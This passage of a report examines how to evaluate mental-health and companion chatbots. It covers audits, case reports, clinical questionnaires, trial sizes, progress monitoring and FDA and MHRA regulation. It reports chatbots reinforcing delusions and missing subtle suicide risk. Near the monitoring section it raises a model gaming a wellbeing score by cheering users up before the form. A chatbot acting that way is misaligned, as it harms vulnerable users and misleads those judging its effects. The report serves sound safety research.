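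The researchers' explanation is close to the harm view. They think the risk arises when behaviour that would support most people, such as validating a feeling, feeds the process that keeps a particular person ill. One of their experiments suggests that such a conversation can still be improved. They replaced the first seriously worrying reply in a conversation with a calmer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies were less worrying, by about 0.4 points, for at least five more turns.

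Conversations in which users sought reassurance received the lowest concern scores of all, contrary to what the harm view predicts. Clinicians believe that reassurance feeds obsessive-compulsive disorder, so a chatbot that repeatedly answers the same anxious question should be a hazard. Current models may recognise compulsive questions and handle them well, or the rating model may have missed the harm in kind answers. Even clinicians found these judgements difficult. The correlation between two clinicians who rated the same reply was only .41, slightly lower than the .49 between clinicians and the model.

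The audit can't measure how often real conversations go wrong, because the researchers instructed the simulated users to draw out harmful replies and to plan their messages accordingly. Those instructions may also explain part of the rise in concern over time. The nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers tested them without the safeguards that companies build into their apps. On the other hand, ten turns is short compared with the conversations that worry clinicians most.

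Chatbots seem to respond better when the danger is obvious. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the company Mpathic tested six leading models and found that they mostly avoided dangerous answers to explicit messages about suicide, but struggled when signs of risk were subtle or built up slowly. In the review by Diel and colleagues, the only empirical study among the seven papers on psychosis similarly found that models were more likely to reinforce delusions when the simulated user only hinted at them, which matters because people in the early stages of psychosis seldom announce it.

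All of this describes what chatbots write. So far, the best evidence on whether it strengthens a person's delusion comes from individual cases.

### What individual cases can establish

*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Hudon, 2026) covers 71 news articles about people who died, were hospitalised or had another psychiatric crisis after using a chatbot. Of the 61 articles with enough detail to classify, 35 were about a suicide and 12 about a psychiatric hospitalisation. The chatbot was ChatGPT in 51 of the 71 articles. Many described intensive use by people who were already vulnerable.

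These numbers count articles, and the 71 articles covered only 36 cases, so a death that many newspapers reported counts many times. Journalists also choose which cases to report. Of the 21 articles about minors, 19 concerned a death, compared with 17 of the 35 about adults, most likely because journalists seldom report on teenagers who recover.

The articles relied mostly on chat logs or screenshots, and only one drew on police or medical records. A genuine chat log can prove that a chatbot encouraged a delusion or failed to direct a suicidal person to help, and one such log is enough to show that a safeguard doesn't always work. But it can't show how the person would have fared without the chatbot. To judge that, we would need to know about earlier illness, drugs, sleep and whatever else was happening at the time, which newspapers often leave out.

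Case reports were persuasive against recovered-memory therapy because what they described was otherwise very rare. Suicide is too common for the same reasoning to work. OpenAI's figures imply that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025. If they died by suicide at roughly the world average rate of 9 per 100,000 a year, about 72,000 of them would die this way each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Some would have talked to it shortly before they died. The count alone can't show whether the 36 cases are coincidences or the known part of a much larger number.

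Kirk and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companions have eased some users' suicidal thoughts. These users' accounts call for the same caution as those of bereaved families, because neither group can know what would have happened without the AI.

### What OpenAI has counted

Companies can see far more conversations than any researcher can. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 1.2 million people according to Bentley (2026), had conversations that explicitly indicated suicidal plans or intent. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT and that 0.07%, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It released new safeguards that month, although Diel and colleagues cite early independent tests that still found risks.

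The estimates come from the company's own automated classifiers, and Diel and colleagues note that nobody outside the company has verified them. The true numbers may well be higher, because such classifiers, like the chatbots themselves, are weakest with people who only hint at what is wrong. They could also be lower, because when a condition is this rare, even a small rate of false alarms can produce most of the positive results. If a classifier wrongly flagged one healthy user in a thousand, it would make 800,000 mistakes among 800 million people, more than the entire estimate for psychosis and mania.

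Even perfect figures of this kind would measure only how many people in a crisis talk to ChatGPT. Most of them were presumably in trouble before they opened it. OpenAI's count would be the same whether the conversation made things worse for one in a hundred of the 1.2 million, which is 12,000 people in a single week, or kept that many safe.

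## How clinical outcome measures could evaluate support and companion models

To find out how people fare after confiding in a chatbot, researchers would have to measure the same people at least twice and compare them with similar people who had not used it. Psychotherapy researchers have spent decades working out what to ask, how large a change must be to be meaningful, and how many people a trial needs to rule out harm. Most of this work applies to therapy chatbots, but it needs more adapting for companion chatbots.

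### What the questionnaires ask

| Questionnaire | What people rate | What it could miss in a chatbot user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PHQ-9 | Nine symptoms of depression over two weeks | Mania, delusions |
| GAD-7 | Seven symptoms of anxiety over two weeks | Calm that depends on constant reassurance |
| OQ-45 | 45 statements about distress, relationships, and work or study | Whether the relationships are with people |
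| CORE-OM | 34 statements about wellbeing, problems, functioning and risk over a week | Whether the support comes from people |
| Working Alliance Inventory | Bond, and agreement on goals and tasks | Whether the user is getting better |
| Negative Effects Questionnaire | 32 unwanted effects, how bad they were, and whether the treatment caused them | Harm the user hasn't noticed |
| UCLA Loneliness Scale | How often they lack company or feel left out | Isolation that a companion makes bearable |
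| Dependence scales | Loss of control, distress without the chatbot | The difference between relying on a tool and needing a friend |

The PHQ-9 is short and well tested, but all nine questions concern depression. People rate how often each symptom has bothered them, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). Suppose a man has been staying up until four every morning working with a chatbot on a theory he thinks will overturn physics. He feels hopeful, energetic and important, and he isn't bothered by how little he sleeps. His PHQ-9 score may well fall while he becomes manic. A study of general assistants therefore also needs questions about mania and unusual beliefs, and an interview for anyone whose answers are worrying.

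The GAD-7 also doesn't measure reassurance-seeking. A woman with health anxiety who asks a chatbot about her symptoms twenty times a day may report little worry, because each answer calms her for a while. Researchers would have to ask how often she seeks reassurance, or how she feels on a day without the chatbot.

The OQ-45 and the CORE-OM cover more of a person's life, including how well they get on with others. Both questionnaires date from the 1990s, when there was no need to specify that "others" means people. The CORE-OM asks whether respondents have felt they have someone to turn to for support. A Replika user who turns to Replika could truthfully agree, so her score could improve while she loses touch with her friends. The simplest fix is to ask such questions twice, once about people and once about AI.

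Loneliness scales raise the same difficulty, but they are less obviously wrong. If loneliness is a painful feeling, someone whose companion app has removed that feeling is no longer lonely. Researchers who also care whether anyone would notice if that person fell ill have to ask about that separately.

The alliance questionnaire can help explain a result, but it can't replace a measure of outcome. Bloch-Elkouby, Eubanks and colleagues (2019), in *The Difficult Task of Assessing and Interpreting Treatment Deterioration*, describe L., a 60-year-old man who had 30 sessions of CBT in a New York research programme. He and his therapist had a difficult start but developed a strong alliance, and he was highly satisfied with the treatment. But his scores for symptoms and for problems with other people got clearly worse, which L. blamed on the therapy ending.

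One case proves little, but Bloch-Elkouby and colleagues also cite two studies in which clients who had deteriorated were as likely to be satisfied as clients who had improved, though older studies found that satisfied clients did better. A chatbot company that judges its product by star ratings and returning users could easily have many customers like L.

The Negative Effects Questionnaire comes closest to measuring harm directly, and it includes dependence on the treatment. But it can only detect harm that people notice and attribute to the chatbot, so the man with the theory of physics would probably report no negative effects.

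### When a change in score is real

People who fill in the same questionnaire twice seldom get the same score, even if their depression hasn't changed. They slept badly, or they read a question differently. The reliable change threshold is the size a change has to exceed before we can put it down to more than this kind of error:

threshold = 1.96 × SD × √2 × √(1 − reliability)

SD is the standard deviation of scores at the start. Reliability is the correlation between two sets of scores from people who haven't changed, so a perfectly consistent questionnaire would have a reliability of 1. For the PHQ-9, take a standard deviation of 5.5 points and a reliability of 0.84:

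1. The typical error in one score is 5.5 × √(1 − 0.84) = 5.5 × 0.4 = 2.2 points.
2. A change involves two scores, each with its own error, so the typical error in a change is 2.2 × √2 = 3.1 points.
3. If errors follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie within 1.96 times that figure, and 1.96 × 3.1 is about 6.1 points.

A user whose PHQ-9 score rises from 12 to 16 may just have had a bad day, but a rise from 12 to 19 almost certainly means she has got worse. The threshold for a reliable change is slightly above 6 points, although services that use the PHQ-9 commonly round it down to 6.

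The threshold depends on which reliability figure researchers use. It would be just under 5 points with a reliability of 0.90 and just over 7 with 0.78, so two teams could report quite different deterioration rates from the same data. Researchers should choose the figure before they see any results.

Even with a well-chosen threshold, about 2.5% of users would appear to have deteriorated if nobody's depression had changed. That is half the 5% deterioration rate typical in therapy for depression. A control group corrects for these false cases because its members' scores are subject to the same errors.

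Reliable change works less well for people who start out healthy. Most users of a general assistant would score low on the PHQ-9, and someone who starts at 4 can't improve by 6 points but can worsen by that much. A study that only compared how many users improved and how many deteriorated would therefore make the assistant look harmful. The opposite problem, starting too near the top of the scale to get worse, seems rare in treatment. *Negative effects in psychotherapy* (Rozental, Castonguay and colleagues, 2018) cites an analysis in which it applied to only 1.9% of 2,866 patients.

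We also cannot compare deterioration rates between products with different users. Rozental and colleagues report that in one study of routine care, 6.9% of psychiatric patients deteriorated, compared with 1.8% of primary care patients. The psychiatric clinics presumably saw people who were more ill, so their higher rate doesn't necessarily mean they did anything wrong. Similarly, a chatbot that attracts desperate people will have a higher rate than an equally good one that attracts mildly stressed people.

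### How many users it takes to find harm

Small trials can miss serious harm. The Therabot trial assigned 106 people to its chatbot. Suppose that in another trial, nobody among 106 chatbot users attempts suicide. At the usual 95% confidence level, that result rules out only rates above 2.8%, because a true rate of 2.8% would still produce no attempts about 5% of the time (0.972^106). Among a million users, 2.8% is 28,000 people. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of users, so ruling out a rate above one in a thousand would take about 3,000 users with no attempts.

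Deterioration is more common, but it also happens without treatment, so researchers have to compare two rates. Say 5% of people deteriorate in the control group and 10% with the chatbot. The number needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, is roughly

7.85 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² = about 430

where 7.85 combines the usual standard of significance with the 80% chance. A trial with 105 people in each group, about the size of the Therabot trial, would have less than a 30% chance of noticing that a chatbot had doubled the rate of deterioration. One with 270 in each group, like Limbic's, would have about a 60% chance.

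Missing answers can hide harm. Suppose 200 people use a chatbot, 160 complete the final questionnaire, and eight of those 160 (5%) have deteriorated. If half of the 40 who didn't complete it had also deteriorated, the rate among all 200 would be 14%. Researchers who want to measure harm have to keep in touch with people who stop using the chatbot, by telephone if necessary.

Researchers also look for harm far less often in psychotherapy trials than in drug trials. An adverse event is anything bad that happens during treatment, such as a hospital admission, whether or not the treatment caused it. *Adverse effects of psychotherapy* (Klatte, Strauss and colleagues, 2018) cites a review of treatments for persistent depression in which one of nine psychotherapy trials reported anything about adverse events, compared with 39 of 42 drug trials. Only 26% of trials of digital mental health products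 reported adverse events in their main results, according to the *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies (DMHTs)* (2025) from the MHRA, the British agency that regulates medicines and medical devices. Trial staff find more adverse events if they ask every participant the same questions than if they wait for complaints.

### Warning a therapist, or a chatbot

Therapists are poor at predicting which of their clients will get worse. *The use of borderline personality disorder severity index-iv feedback* describes a study in which therapists expected 3 of 550 clients to deteriorate, but 40 did.

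Progress monitoring helps therapists forecast more accurately how clients will do. Clients fill in a questionnaire such as the OQ-45 before each session, and software compares the score with the usual course of clients who started at the same level. The software warns the therapist if, for example, those clients had typically improved by the fourth session but this one has got much worse. Some versions also give the therapist "clinical support tools" for checking common causes of deterioration, such as a weak alliance, low motivation, lack of support from family and friends, or a recent misfortune.

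Rozental and colleagues report that monitoring cut deterioration from 23.2% to 15.2%, and that adding tools for solving the problem cut it to 8.5%. These rates are above the usual 5%, probably because they describe clients who were already doing badly. If the figures are right, the warnings from monitoring alone prevented deterioration in about eight of every 100 such clients, and adding the tools prevented it in nearly seven more. *Enhancing treatment outcome of patients at risk of treatment failure* similarly found that warnings to therapists and support tools both helped prevent treatment failure, while a third form of feedback did not.

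The average benefit across all clients is much smaller. De Jong, Conijn and colleagues (2021), in *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out*, combined 58 studies with 21,699 patients and found an effect on symptoms of 0.15. An earlier meta-analysis, summarised in *Efficacy of immediate patient feedback in emergency psychiatry*, found an effect of 0.10, with no benefit remaining at follow-up. We would expect this if monitoring mainly helps the minority of clients who are off course. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes*, a review of ten meta-analyses, finds somewhat stronger effects for those clients, and more evidence for common problems than for very severe disorders.

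A chatbot could collect the same signal at almost no cost by asking a user a few questions each week and comparing her answers with the usual progress of people who started at a similar point. If she is doing worse than expected, the chatbot could ask what has changed, drop an exercise that isn't working, stop returning to a topic that leaves her feeling worse, or suggest that she talk to someone she trusts. A service with clinicians could alert one of them.

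Questionnaire feedback may not work as well for chatbots as it does in therapy. A therapist who gets a warning can think about the client between sessions, discuss her with a supervisor and notice things she hasn't mentioned. With a chatbot, the response to the warning would come from the same program that had failed to help. The program would also get no answers from users who stop filling in the questionnaire, and some of those will be the ones in most trouble. A randomised trial could show fairly cheaply whether the feedback helps. All users would fill in the questionnaire, but the program would adapt to the answers for only half of them, while anyone at immediate risk would get help in both groups.

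Developers would have to avoid training the model to lower the score it monitors. Rozental and colleagues recommend that studies of progress monitoring use one questionnaire for feedback and another to measure the outcome. This precaution is more important with a language model, because a model rewarded whenever a user's PHQ-9 score fell might learn to help people recover, but it might also learn to cheer them up just before they fill in the form.

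### Tests of replies and tests of outcomes

Developers and researchers usually evaluate AI emotional support by testing the model's text in one of three ways, rather than by measuring users' symptoms. They do this because testing text takes hours, while an outcome trial takes months.

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts or another model score single replies | Whether a reply is accurate, kind and safe to send | How the person reacts, and whether replies stay safe after fifty turns |
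| A model plays a client for a whole conversation | Whether mistakes build up, and whether a new version is worse than the last | Whether real users behave like that, and whether the mistakes hurt them |
| A checklist of crisis messages | Whether the model gives emergency advice when the danger is plain | Whether it notices hints, and whether anyone follows the advice |
| Outcome trial | Whether users end up better or worse than they otherwise would | Which feature of the model was responsible, and whether the next version will do the same |

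Testing a model's replies before release is essential. No one should run a trial to find out whether a model gives a suicidal teenager dangerous advice, and such situations would rarely come up in a trial with a few hundred participants. Tests with simulated clients can present these situations thousands of times and show whether a model treats the same problem differently when the user's age or dialect changes.

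But these tests rest on the unchecked assumption that models with better scores are better for people. Kirk and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to doubt this, since the warmer versions of their model made people feel better understood but did not make them healthier. In medicine, treatments that improved a predictor of health have even done harm. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats predicted sudden death. The drugs suppressed them, but in a later large trial, more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo.

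Researchers could test whether benchmark scores predict clinical outcomes by randomly assigning users to, say, four versions of a model with different scores for three months. If people with the high-scoring versions ended up less depressed, developers could use the benchmark with some confidence to judge later versions. If users' outcomes were unrelated to the scores, the benchmark would still be useful for catching dangerous replies, but a company could not cite it as evidence that its product helps. Researchers could also have simulated clients, including the ones that react to ruptures, talk to the same four versions, then check whether the results predict which version real users do best with.

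Companies update their models faster than researchers can finish an outcome trial, so by the time a twelve-month result appears, nobody may be using the model that was tested. Companies could address this by running a comparison with every update. They would keep a few thousand consenting users, chosen at random, on the old version for some months and give both groups the same questionnaires. If the update made people worse, the difference would show within weeks, while the new model was still in use.

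### Designs for a companion

Researchers running a therapy trial can check whether clients have recovered by the twelfth session. Companion users may have nothing to recover from, and many intend to continue indefinitely. Their aims also differ. A widower who wants some conversation in the evening may not be trying to make friends, so it would be unfair to judge his companion by the standard of a student who hopes to become less shy. Researchers could ask users at the start what they want from a companion and check later whether they got it. They should also ask all users about things a companion might damage without the user minding.

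Earlier studies compared companions with word games, a journal or texting a stranger. These comparisons are useful to someone deciding how to spend a spare half hour, but researchers need a more closely matched control to learn which part of a companion helps or harms. A 2025 briefing from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates software that treats illness, describes how to build such a control. Both groups should use equally engaging products for about the same time, and the products should differ only in the feature being tested. A trial could compare a full companion with a version that lacks one feature, such as its memory of past conversations, its declarations of affection, or the messages it sends when the user has been away.

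Follow-up should last at least a year, because the experiments so far ran for a few weeks and people may keep a companion for much longer. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for digital self-help for eating disorders* (2026) suggests what to measure. NICE, which advises the English health service on which treatments to use, found no evidence on that kind of software beyond three to six months. It wants comparative data on relapse, quality of life, days missed from school or work, and use of other services. Missed days are worth recording alongside mood because someone who has withdrawn into a companion might still report a good mood but would find it harder to overlook long absences from work.

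For people who already use an AI companion, the most informative experiment is probably to have some of them stop temporarily. Researchers cannot ethically assign people to years of heavy use, but they can offer to pay a large group of willing users to stop for four weeks, then randomly choose who stops now and who continues for now. Hunt Allcott and other economists did this with Facebook in 2018. People who deactivated their accounts for four weeks spent more time with friends and family and reported slightly better wellbeing.

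With a companion, the course of the break would be as informative as its end:

| Users on a break, compared with the others | Likely meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Worse for several days, then the same | They were attached to it, but it was doing little for their health |
| Worse for the whole four weeks | It was giving them something they could not replace in that time |
| Better by the end | It had been taking up time or attention that they used better elsewhere |

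Researchers who measured only once, after three days, would mistake the first pattern for the second. Users of the Soulmate app grieved when it closed, and L. blamed the end of his therapy for his decline, so researchers should expect some distress at the start of the break. They would have to exclude people at risk of suicide, let anyone resume using the companion at any time, and check whether participants had switched to another chatbot. They should also compare participants by their original group, since those who end the break early probably missed the companion most. The results would apply only to people willing to stop for money, which leaves out the most attached users.

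Studies should directly measure how a companion affects its user's human relationships. Participants could record how many people they saw in person that week, whom they would call in an emergency at night, and whether they had made up after their last quarrel. Rozental and colleagues discuss asking relatives and friends as well as the client, which could reveal effects of companions that users miss. For example, a woman may feel that her marriage has improved since she began telling her troubles to an app, while her husband has noticed only that she no longer tells him anything. Relatives aren't neutral either, and may dislike a change that is good for the client, such as her standing up to them.

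### What regulators have asked for

On 6 November 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met to discuss chatbots as mental health treatment. By then the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, none of them for mental health. The agency asked the committee to consider a hypothetical therapy chatbot that doctors would prescribe to depressed adults who had refused ordinary therapy.

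The committee's requests would have ruled out much of the existing evidence. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records its view that waiting lists may not be ideal controls, and that developers need new measures alongside the old ones. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) gives more detail:

- Trials should exclude as few people as possible.
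- Outcomes should go beyond the PHQ-9 and include how well people function in daily life.
- Developers should report how often the chatbot misses a safety problem, such as a suicidal user.
- Testing should start under a clinician's supervision and reduce it in steps.
- After release, companies should watch for overuse and for gradual changes in how the model behaves.

The committee wanted even stronger evidence, including long trials by independent investigators, for a version sold without a prescription. It saw the most risk in a chatbot that diagnosed and treated several conditions on its own.

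Two of these requests conflict. Trials that admit suicidal or psychotic people would provide evidence about the users most likely to come to harm, but they also need enough staff to protect these participants. Starting with close supervision is a sensible compromise, though it means the first trials will test a safer product than the one people eventually use alone. Counting the safety problems that the software misses is also hard, because someone has to read the conversations in which it found nothing wrong.

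The speakers disagreed about how to regulate a product that keeps changing. Nicholas Jacobson of the Therabot team thought developers should test their own models continuously while the FDA audits the process. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected that the agency too often approves products first and looks into problems later. Two speakers from MIT wanted companies to let independent researchers test their models directly. This would make benchmark scores easier to check, but the researchers would still need access to users to learn about outcomes.

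In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices generally. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes an approach modelled on how doctors train and qualify. A product would first pass benchmarks of knowledge and safe behaviour, then go through "clinical confirmation". That could mean conversations with actors who play patients, a trial run in which nobody uses the software's answers, or a study with real patients. For a therapy chatbot, only a study with patients can show whether depression improves, and the FDA has not specified which outcomes and sample sizes it would want.

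The paper also discusses whether the agency could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This would be a bad trade if monitoring meant collecting complaints, because depression, like suicide, is too common for individual reports to show what caused it. It would make more sense if companies had to keep a randomised comparison group after release. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered this kind of trade before and has seldom followed through.

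None of this is binding. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither draft nor final guidance, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away. The agency received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

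Britain is at a similar stage. The MHRA's *Digital Mental Health Technology* says a standard for trials of such products is due in early 2027. The standard will include recommendations on control groups, samples, safety, engagement and length of follow-up. On 23 November 2026, the MHRA and NICE opened a scheme in which developers and regulators will work together on how to evaluate AI products for mental health. The MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) cites research in which 37% of adults had used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing, and says some of these chatbots may not count as medical devices.

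That exception probably covers most of the people this evidence concerns. The American committee's chair said the meeting was not about generally available AI tools, and Covington notes that the 2026 paper doesn't settle which functions make a program a medical device. A company that claims to treat depression may therefore have to run trials, while one that offers a loving companion to depressed people may not. Diana Zuckerman, who runs a health research centre, told the committee that this distinction doesn't work, because vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, whose app Ash is sold as a wellness product, argued that existing rules already deal with the main risks. The studies of loneliness and dependence support Zuckerman on at least one point: people seek emotional support mostly from general assistants, so a rule based on a product's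 stated purpose will miss most of the conversations.

### Privacy and consent

Measuring users' mental health means keeping records of it, and many people confide in a chatbot because they think nobody is keeping records. A weekly PHQ-9 would give a technology company a history of each user's depression, including answers to the ninth question, about thoughts of death or self-harm. Hackers could steal this history, a court could demand it, and the company might be tempted to use it to sell something. The FDA's committee raised concerns about data ownership and commercial incentives.

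Companies could replace the questionnaire with software that estimates users' moods from their conversations. This would be more convenient. It would also be considerably more intrusive, because people can decline to fill in a form but can't easily tell when a program is assessing them.

A company can evaluate a product without monitoring individual users, which answers much of the objection. To find out whether a chatbot doubles the rate of deterioration, researchers need about 430 people in each group, not 800 million. The company could invite volunteers, tell them that it will compare versions of the product, and have a university hold their answers and return only the group results. The study would create no mental health records for anyone else. Volunteers aren't typical, though. Fewer than one in five people replied to the British surveys of therapy patients, so researchers would have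 to make a particular effort to recruit heavy and unhappy users.

Progress monitoring can't work that way, because a warning is useless unless it can be linked to a particular user. The user should decide whether to switch monitoring on, who sees the result and when the data is deleted. She should know beforehand what will happen if she reports suicidal thoughts. A user who is asked about suicide may assume that somebody will respond. In the Therabot trial somebody did, because staff reviewed the messages in near real time. If a companion company asked the question but had nobody to read the answers, users could report that they were in danger and get no help.

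Rozental and colleagues acknowledge that emphasizing the risks of therapy too much could weaken a client's hope of getting better, but they still recommend telling every client about the risks, because no one has shown that this information does harm. They also describe therapists who resist monitoring because they fear their employers will compare them with colleagues, and they worry that the most severely ill patients would then be sent elsewhere. Chatbot companies would have the same incentive if regulators published their deterioration rates, because the easiest way to improve the rate would be to turn away the people most likely to get worse. Any published rate should therefore come with a count of the users the company refused.
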